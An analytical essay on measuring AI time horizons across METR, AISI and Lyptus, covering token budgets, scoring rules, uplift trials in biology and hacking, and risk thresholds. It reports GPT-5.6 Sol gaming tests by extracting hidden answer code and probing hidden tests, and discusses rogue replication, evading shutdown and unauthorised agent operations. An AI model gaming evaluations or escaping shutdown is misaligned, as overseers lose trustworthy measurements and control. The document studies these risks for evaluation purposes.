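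A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, proposes a measure that combines the two approaches. It keeps human time as the scale but replaces the fixed success rate with the success rate of METR's baseliners. The horizon is then the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human one. Below that length the model is more reliable than the baseliners, and above it they are more reliable than the model. If *h* and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and *H* and *B* are the baseliners', the curves cross at the length *t* for which

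log₂ *t* = (β log₂ *h* − *B* log₂ *H*) ÷ (β − *B*)

The baseliners have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38. GPT-5 has a longer horizon, 137 minutes, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at a task length of about 4.5 hours, where both succeed about 36% of the time.

The post argues that this is a fairer test of whether AI has reached human level than METR's fixed success rates of 50% and 80%. METR's human curve implies that baseliners would complete only 22% of 16-hour tasks and about 3% of month-long ones, so a model could surpass people at every length without reaching a 50% horizon of a month. The crossing point grew faster than METR's 50% horizon, doubling every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8.

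The argument is sound in principle, since METR has never shown that people reach 50% on very long tasks. But the human curve is weak evidence for it. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made the baseliners' horizon of about 1.5 hours artificially low. Taken at face value, that horizon would have meant that the best models were about to overtake skilled professionals.

The post's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how unstable the measure is. The model's slope was 0.40 and the baseliners' was 0.38, so the denominator in the formula was close to zero, and the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. With a model slope of 0.45 and the same 50% horizon, they would have crossed at about 1,700 hours. METR has since corrected the fitting mistake that made its curves too flat, so the crossing point would probably be lower now, unless the human slope changed just as much.

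Assuming that people perform better has an even larger effect. If people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 would fall behind them on tasks longer than 35.9 minutes, slightly earlier than the less capable GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 39.4 minutes. The post acknowledges that the 444 billion figure shouldn't be taken literally and that METR needs better human baselines.

The author considers the projected date when models overtake people to be more robust. It moves only from September 2026 to April 2027 if people are assumed to complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. However, the projection extends a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and the author warns that the statistical support for this shape depends heavily on which models are included. To make the crossing point useful, a tester would have to pay people enough to keep working on long tasks, give them a stated time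 limit, and record how many succeed.

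## Comparing results from organisations that tested differently

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, which is mostly software work, and 3.2 hours on a suite of hacking tasks from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. The model, the method and the success rate are the same, but METR and Lyptus used different token budgets and different people. Those differences alone could account for most of the gap, so the two results are not enough to establish that Opus 4.6 is much worse at hacking than at programming.

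### How Lyptus, AISI and METR test

Lyptus grew out of Peters's work on hacking horizons. In his 2025 study, he estimated most task lengths himself or with an AI model. Ten security professionals helped him with the new study. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that it used seven benchmarks, including CyBench, and that the professionals calibrated time estimates for 291 tasks.

Lyptus can't have timed every task many times. One of the seven benchmarks, CyBashBench, is a set of exercises in writing shell commands. According to *Think Fast*, 36 of its 127 tasks have real timings. Peters's grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, puts the cost of the expert participants at about $10,000. At the $100 an hour that METR advertises, this would pay for 100 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. Lyptus therefore probably relied on estimates or single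 attempts for many of its longer tasks.

The UK's AISI reports its cyber horizons at an 80% success rate. The three organisations compare as follows:

| | METR | AISI | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 228, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | 96 in cybersecurity (July 2026) | 291 in cybersecurity |
| Success rate | 50% and 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Token budget | METR checks that each model had enough | 2.5 million | 2 million |
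| Task lengths | Contractors' times for most tasks | Experts' times for over a third, estimates for the rest | Estimates that ten professionals calibrated |
| Recent doubling time | 4.2 months | 4.7 months | 5.7 months |

Most of the difference between AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Lyptus's 3-hour horizon could come from the success rate. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 79 minutes. With a slope of 0.4 it would be 3 hours, and with 0.9 it would be 47 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 is also older than Opus 4.6 and isn't among the models that Clark lists for the Lyptus study.

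The doubling times agree better than the horizons do, as one would expect if the organisations' task lengths differ by a roughly constant factor. But the three figures cover different periods and models. AISI calculated the 4.2 months for METR from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024. AISI's own figure of 4.7 months excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which performed well above the trend. AISI's estimate was 8 months in November 2025, and it changed over the next three months by more than the three organisations' estimates now differ.

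### What a larger token budget does

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex with 10 million tokens per task instead of 2 million. The model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4. If the larger budget raised Opus 4.6's horizon by the same factor, its horizon on Lyptus's tasks would be about 10.8 hours, close to METR's 12.

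*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an anonymous summary, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. If this unconfirmed account is right, part of the increase to 10.5 hours would come from giving the model a second chance. Suppose that a model always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails another third, and has an even chance on the rest, which is roughly what METR found for GPT-5. Rerunning its failures once with the same token budget per attempt would raise its success rate from 50% to 58%. With a slope of 0.6, this would make the horizon about 1.5 times as long. The larger budget would then explain a factor of about 2.3 rather than 3.4.

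The summary also lists no Lyptus task longer than 6.8 hours. If that is right, the 10.5-hour figure lies beyond the tested range and depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

There is better evidence that the token budget affects results on hacking tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised the budget on some of its private tasks to 50 million tokens and gave the models a tool for condensing their history, so that they could keep working after filling their memory. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own private hacking tests. Both older and newer models did substantially better with the extra budget, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

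AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. If all the tasks took people 8 hours and the slope of the logistic curve were 0.6, the model's 50% horizon would grow from 16 minutes to 3 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a similar relationship on simulated networks, where seven models kept improving with larger budgets without reaching a plateau.

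A low token budget makes the same tasks harder, which keeps a test suite useful for longer. AISI says that without its cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. But a horizon measured with the cap describes a model under a limit that a real attacker might not have.

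A fixed cap makes it easier to compare models under the same conditions, but it can also make progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Suppose two models came out a year apart and, under a low cap, the newer one's horizon is four times as long, which means the horizon doubled every six months. If a budget five times larger leaves the older model's horizon unchanged but multiplies the newer one's by 3.4, the newer model's horizon is 13.6 times as long, and the doubling time falls to about 3.2 months.

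Extra tokens may not help as much on METR's tasks. AISI notes that METR's results suggest performance on some software tasks may stop improving at high token budgets. METR also checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens, so its 12-hour figure should depend less on the token cap than Lyptus's 3.2-hour figure.

The same token budget can cost very different amounts with different models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. A token cap works for comparing models under the same limit, but a cost cap is better for estimating what an attacker with a given sum could do.

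*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, shows the effect of its cost caps without new runs. It ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on CyBench with a budget of $2.10, then replayed the recorded runs as if they had stopped at $0.80. The success rate was 86.4% at $2.10 and 76.1% at $0.80. At a slope of 0.6, the larger budget would make the horizon about 2.2 times as long. Both figures come from the same runs, so luck can't explain the difference, but a model that knew it had less to spend might have worked differently.

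### What else could explain the gap for Opus 4.6

The ratio between METR's figure and Lyptus's is 3.75, and several other differences could contribute to it:

- Lyptus's professionals were working in their own specialty, while some of METR's contractors lacked the expertise for their tasks. If Lyptus's people were twice as fast as METR's would have been, its horizons are half as long for that reason alone.
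- METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. A tester who skips this step gets lower scores.
- METR's 12 hours is the highest of its own estimates. Its lowest alternative, about 5 hours and 20 minutes, would reduce the ratio to 1.7.
- Hacking may really be harder for the model than programming.

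The published results can't separate these, or even show whether Opus 4.6 is better at hacking or at software. If it gained as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex apparently did, its hacking horizon would be 10.8 hours. METR's estimate of its software horizon, after correcting for noisy task lengths, is 7 hours and 38 minutes, so the model would look better at hacking.

METR could narrow down the causes of the gap without recruiting anyone, because its suite contains cybersecurity tasks. It could calculate a separate time horizon for those tasks, which would keep the organisation and testing procedure the same and change mainly the field, although it may have too few of them for a precise result. Lyptus's professionals could also attempt a sample of METR's tasks, which would show how much of the gap comes from using different people. Finally, a tester could run Opus 4.6 on Lyptus's tasks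 with METR's scaffold and budget.

The order of the models is more reliable than their horizons in hours. Lyptus estimates almost equal horizons for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, at 3.2 and 3.1 hours. AISI also found them comparable, using its own tasks and experts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as both at all four of AISI's difficulty levels. The same models still performed about equally well when AISI used 50 million tokens and its full suite instead of the 70-task subset it keeps for historical comparisons.

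Gaps between models can also be expressed in months, which removes the human times from the comparison. Lyptus estimates that GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. AISI puts GLM-5.2 four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro five. These are different models, but the estimates are close for two organisations that share neither tasks nor experts. The gap also depends on the kind of task. On AISI's simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier.

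### Cheating and refusals

Two organisations can disagree about the same model even if they run the same tasks with the same budget, because they may count the results differently. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

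| Runs in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | Not given |

The first rule, which is METR's standard one, gives Sol about the same horizon as Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. An organisation that didn't look for cheating would have found a horizon more than 20 times as long as Opus 4.6's and had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

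Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Excluding those runs avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A better method is to close the loophole and run the task again, but this takes time, and the model may find another loophole.

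METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold affect how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore cheat in one organisation's tests and not in another's, and the two organisations would get different time horizons even under the same scoring rule. Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests, because finding an unintended way into a system is part of the skill being tested. A tester has to decide in advance which systems are targets and which belong to the test itself.

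Refusals can distort a comparison just as badly. On a hard version of CyBench, *Beyond Success Rate* reports scores of 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 79.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 65.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But Sol refused 90.6% of its attempts and succeeded on essentially all the rest, so its score clearly reflects how often it refused, not its skill. Without refusals, it might still have scored below 100%, because the challenges it accepted may have been easier or less harmful-looking.

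Refusal rates can depend on the tester's level of access, so two testers could get different scores from a model with the same name. The evaluators' account passed one of OpenAI's identity checks in July 2026, and the study separates its GPT-5.6 results from before and after the check. Refusals are also sometimes easy to get around. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI tried again a few times.

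### Test tasks and a company's own work

METR, AISI and Lyptus each chose a set of tasks and gave the same ones to every model, whereas OpenAI's figures describe research tasks that came up inside the company. OpenAI's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes in October 2026, and Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, and that real work is messier. METR agrees that this matters. The models it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

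Different standards of success could by themselves produce a gap as large as the one between OpenAI's figures and METR's. Suppose a model's code passes the automatic tests on 60% of two-hour programming tasks, but a colleague would accept only half of those solutions. If the slope is 0.6 under both standards, the model's 50% horizon is about 3 hours and 10 minutes by the first standard and 45 minutes by the second. The first horizon is more than four times the second for identical work. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is about five times the one implied by OpenAI's data.

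People also choose which work to give an agent. If OpenAI's staff keep for themselves the tasks they expect it to fail, its success rate will overstate how well it would do on the company's work as a whole. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. OpenAI's horizons would then grow too slowly as well, which weakens Naam's argument that they disprove METR's trend. A company could check for this by giving an old and a new model the same sample of past tasks.

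OpenAI's own figures are more useful than METR's for deciding how much research to delegate at OpenAI. They are much less useful for comparing developers, because staff at other companies have different tasks, habits and standards for accepting work. Naam also notes that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

### An apparent tie between two developers

Suppose that developer A reports a 50% horizon of 3 hours for its newest model, and developer B reports an 80% horizon of 40 minutes for its own. Both tested hacking. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so A's 80% horizon is

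180 ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 36 minutes

The two models seem to be practically tied. But the tie assumes that A's slope is 0.6 and that both developers tested under the same conditions. This is what happens to A's 80% horizon if one of these assumptions is wrong:

| Change | A's 80% horizon | B's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 min | 40 min |
| A's slope is 0.4 | 16 min | 40 min |
| A's slope is 0.9 | 62 min | 40 min |
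| B's experts would do A's tasks in half the time | 18 min | 40 min |
| A used 2 million tokens and B used 10 million | 2 h 3 min | 40 min |

The last row shows the result if A's model had the same budget as B's and its horizon grew by a factor of 3.4, as GPT-5.3 Codex's apparently did. The tie then becomes a threefold lead for A. If A had used the larger budget and B the smaller one, B would lead instead. Changing the slope within the range shown has a smaller effect than changing the budget.

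Errors can also cancel out. If A had the smaller token budget but its experts were slow, its adjusted horizon would be about an hour, and the models would look similar again. A reader who knows only the two published horizons can't tell a real tie from two large errors in opposite directions.

Testing the same model would help organisations compare their results more than any formula would. If organisations A and B both tested Opus 4.6 and A's horizon for it was three times B's at the same success rate, B could multiply its other horizons by three to put them roughly on A's scale. This assumes that the ratio is the same for other models, which they could check with a second shared model. METR and Lyptus have two models in common, because METR added GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart on the same day as Opus 4.6. If one conversion factor works for both models, METR's horizon for GPT-5.3-Codex should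 also be about 3.75 times Lyptus's, or 11 to 12 hours. A very different figure would mean that the differences in test conditions affect even two models released in the same period differently.

The common models should be recent. An old model that gains nothing from extra tokens would suggest that A's and B's token budgets don't matter, when the budgets might matter a great deal for their newest models.

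### What a report should state

Existing advice covers different parts of the problem. AISI asks evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a tight budget. It says that not all organisations do this yet. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests covers the human participants, including who they were and how their conditions differed from the model's.

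For time horizons, a reader needs some of both and a few things that are specific to the fitted curve. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the success rate and the slope, or the model's success rate in several ranges of task length;
- who the people were, how many tasks they completed under test conditions, where the other lengths came from, and what happened to failed human attempts;
- the longest task, and the number of tasks near or above the horizon;
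- the scaffold, the limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and the number of attempts per task;
- how the tester counted cheating and refusals, and the result under another rule if it makes a large difference;
- the exact version of the model, and any safeguards that were active during the test.

The version matters because a model can change without getting a new name. AISI published results for Mythos Preview and later received a newer version. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one no model had solved before.

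Outside testers should also state how long they had the model and whether the developer could change the report. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

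Most of the conversions in this section would be unnecessary if testers published the result of every run with the task's length and the tokens used. Readers could then calculate any success rate they liked, fit the same curve to both sets of results, and see what would have happened under a smaller token budget. Testers could do this without publishing the tasks themselves. METR already releases raw data and analysis code, and Lyptus has put its data on GitHub and Hugging Face.

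## What a place on a human scale says about danger

A time horizon or a percentile measures how well a model does on test tasks. Harm usually requires more than a capable model, such as a person who can carry out its advice in a laboratory, or a way past the people who defend a network. Several research groups have therefore measured what people can do with a model's help, or how models do on work closer to a real attack or job.

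### Novices in a biology laboratory

OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94% of the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), was one of the models available to novices in a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. In that trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

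The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI help (6.6%). AI may have helped with cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

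The trial can't show that AI help is useless, because too few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggests that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is most likely, but the data are also compatible with a small disadvantage or with more than twice the success rate.

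### Why good answers didn't lead to finished work

Most participants completed the cell culture task. About 53 people in the AI group did, but only four of them finished the other two tasks. In the internet group, about 42 people completed it, and five of them finished the other two.

Hands-on skill explains less of this than one might expect. Cell culture depends heavily on techniques that people usually learn by watching someone, yet novices did better at it than Hong and colleagues had anticipated. Assembling DNA involves much more planning at a computer, and the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for it. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

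A percentile doesn't show this kind of error. Even o3 got fewer than half of the VCT questions completely right. A virologist might notice a bad suggestion and ask again, while a novice may follow it and lose a week. The test questions also describe the problem in technical language, but a novice in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

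Novices did far better with AI when the whole task took place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI access also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results.

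Both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models probably don't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues had only ten participants for the written questions, though. Their experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with experts is less impressive if the novices took longer. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices sometimes made the answers worse.

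A high percentile thus predicted what novices could answer fairly well, but was a poor predictor of what they could make. It may still matter for danger, because AI help seems to get more people started. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the laboratory tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. But if more people attempt a dangerous project and get further with it, the number who succeed can rise even if each person's chance of success hardly changes.

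Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants couldn't study outside the sessions. But the participants also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would probably have stopped some of them.

### Novices and AI agents in cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026. All 157 participants tried to complete simulated attacks from start to finish, at three levels of difficulty, and half of them could use AI models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

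AI access made little statistically significant difference. It raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. As in the laboratory, AI help was most useful to novices at the beginning. Refusals may have reduced the benefit, because half of the participants with AI access encountered them.

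RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can run commands themselves instead of advising a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models solved every challenge in under an hour each. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The agents cost less than $20 in total, and their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only when processes stopped responding.

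The later study used newer models, and they no longer depended on a novice to carry out their advice. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would show how much each change contributed. One agent also benefited from progress that a different model had made on the target system, so not every run tested a single model's work.

Still, the results suggest that a model's own score is a good guide to danger when the model can do the whole job. A novice then only has to start the model, and can succeed about as often as it does. A time horizon in hacking is therefore more directly relevant to harm than a percentile in virology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

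But the RAND challenges had no defenders, and most hacking benchmarks have none either. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need people or systems that try to detect the attacker and respond.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI has only two simulated networks, or "cyber ranges", so it leaves them out of its time horizons. Attacking one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps.

A time horizon can fail to reflect how well a model performs on a cyber range. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's ordinary suite, but completed the range The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

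A model can fail often at a long attack even if it finds each step easy. If the 32 steps were independent, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of them would complete the whole attack 30% of the time, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would complete it 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability could therefore account for the whole difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and so could luck, since each model had only ten attempts.

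The ranges are still easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to a network that nobody defends. AISI plans to add active defences and says its current evidence doesn't show how well models would do against defended systems in the real world.

The success rate that makes a model dangerous also depends on the attacker. METR and AISI report horizons at 50% or 80%, but a criminal who can attack many companies doesn't need such high rates. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling succeeds at about 14% of 16-hour tasks. If it tried 100 attacks of that length on different companies, it would complete about 14 of them. An attacker who has one target and must avoid being noticed needs a far more reliable model.

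### Messy tasks and whole-work scoring

In software, METR has tested whether its horizons overstate what models can do outside a benchmark. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in METR's original suite on 16 "messiness" factors, such as limited resources, new situations and an environment that changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

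However, models improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. Messiness seems to delay progress rather than stop it, at least over the range METR tested. But even METR's messiest tasks have automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

For its *Research Update* (2025), METR then looked at what automatic scoring misses by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would suggest. METR staff then reviewed the overall quality of 15 of the solutions and judged none good enough to merge (add to the project) without changes.

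Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do everything it was supposed to do. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The model had done useful work, but much less than passing the tests implied.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect disagreement between reviewers. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests.

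The models may be capable of better work than these rejections suggest. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may also do better.

How much this matters for danger depends on the harm. An attacker doesn't care whether a program has documentation or follows a project's style, as long as it works, so automatic tests may be closer to the right standard than a maintainer's approval. But if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, quality matters a great deal, because researchers have to build on the code. In METR's earlier randomised trial, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in early 2025, even though the best models already had horizons of about an hour.

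### How METR used hours to judge risk

METR has used time horizons to assess two dangers. One is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or causes runaway progress in some other way. The other is "rogue replication", in which AI systems avoid being shut down and obtain the computers and money they need to keep running. METR regards both as steps towards a possible AI takeover.

In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and projected how far OpenAI's models could get in the next six months. For each bootstrap sample of its results, it calculated the model's horizon and the past growth rate, then extended the trend. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of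 extending the trend would give horizons below 20 hours.

METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either danger. Models at that level would still fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game just by playing it. Their 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, or 5 hours. METR also expected them to do worse in real settings than on its tasks. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a party.

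METR also argued that the time people spend checking a model's work limits how much AI can speed up AI research. If reviewing and correcting a model's code takes 10% of the time a person would need to write it, the work can't go more than ten times faster, even if the model writes instantly. At 20%, the limit is five times. METR expected checking to take more than 10% of that time in at least some areas, so a tenfold speed-up would require models that need hardly any supervision.

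This is a good argument against a tenfold speed-up, but a smaller speed-up could also be dangerous. METR (2026) made a similar point in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticising Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. METR also thought Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was too small. It still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

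METR argued only that models with horizons below 20 hours were unlikely to cause these two kinds of harm, and the report doesn't say how long a horizon a model would need to cause them. That is easier to defend than a claim that danger begins at a certain number of hours. If models usually do better on benchmarks than in practice, a short horizon is some evidence of safety, but a long one could just mean that the model is good at benchmarks.

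A model that places low on a human scale in one field may still be dangerous in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High risk in cybersecurity and biology but not in AI self-improvement. A limit on the model's time horizon for software tasks, if chosen with AI research in mind, would have missed the cybersecurity and biology risks.

### Should a safety threshold be in hours?

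A threshold in hours can outlast the test it was written for. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on some benchmark, the promise loses its meaning when the benchmark becomes too easy or turns out to have faulty questions. A threshold of 20 hours still makes sense after the tester replaces every task, provided someone measures how long people take to complete the new ones. An expert percentile also compares models with people, but it stops at 100%, and several models have already reached that on the VCT.

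Measuring in hours also makes forecasting possible. METR could project a horizon six months ahead because horizons had grown at a fairly steady rate for years. A developer can use such a projection to prepare safeguards before a model needs them. And people who have never seen a benchmark can discuss whether it would be dangerous to automate a week of a programmer's work.

The main argument against such thresholds is that they depend on every choice made in measuring the horizon. For example, GPT-5's horizon became about one and a half times as long when METR enlarged its task suite. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. If other models' horizons had risen by the same factor, a model with a horizon of about 13 hours on the old suite would have reached a 20-hour threshold on the new one.

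The choice of people could matter even more. Work that takes one of METR's contractors 20 hours might take someone who knows the project between about 1 and 19 hours, depending on whether unfamiliarity multiplies the time or only adds about an hour. METR also hasn't timed the staff of AI companies, whose speed matters most for a threshold about AI research.

These choices matter little while models are far below the threshold. METR recalculated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without seven faulty tasks and got 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting cheating as success instead gave 3 hours 50 minutes, and both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes. The highest estimate was almost twice the published one, but still so far below 20 hours that METR's conclusion didn't change.

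Near the threshold, the same choices can decide whether a model is above or below it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below a 20-hour threshold or far above it depending only on how METR counted cheating. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not fully automate AI research.

A threshold is also useless if the tests can't measure that high. In November 2025, METR estimated the longest horizon its suite could measure by combining the best result on each task from any model. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. METR therefore had not shown that the suite could measure the 20-hour horizon used in its risk argument.

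Very long horizons may also mean something different from short ones. In April 2026, METR reported that agents could already complete some programming tasks in the *MirrorCode* benchmark that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a program of 16,000 lines. Success on these software tasks doesn't show that a model can do weeks of less clearly defined work. A METR researcher makes the same distinction in the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessing that horizons on METR's kind of task would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026 and already did on some extremely well-specified tasks. The researcher also wondered whether the idea of a time horizon breaks down for projects of several weeks. Several people can often divide such a project among themselves, which is almost impossible with a one-hour task, so the project's total hours may be a poorer measure of its difficulty.

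METR now bases its risk assessments on much more than time horizons. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* asked whether AI agents inside four leading companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission. A time horizon is evidence only about the means. The report concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but couldn't make them very hard to stop. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* likewise asks whether a company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Two companies could run the same model, with the same time horizon, and get different answers because one supervises it more closely.
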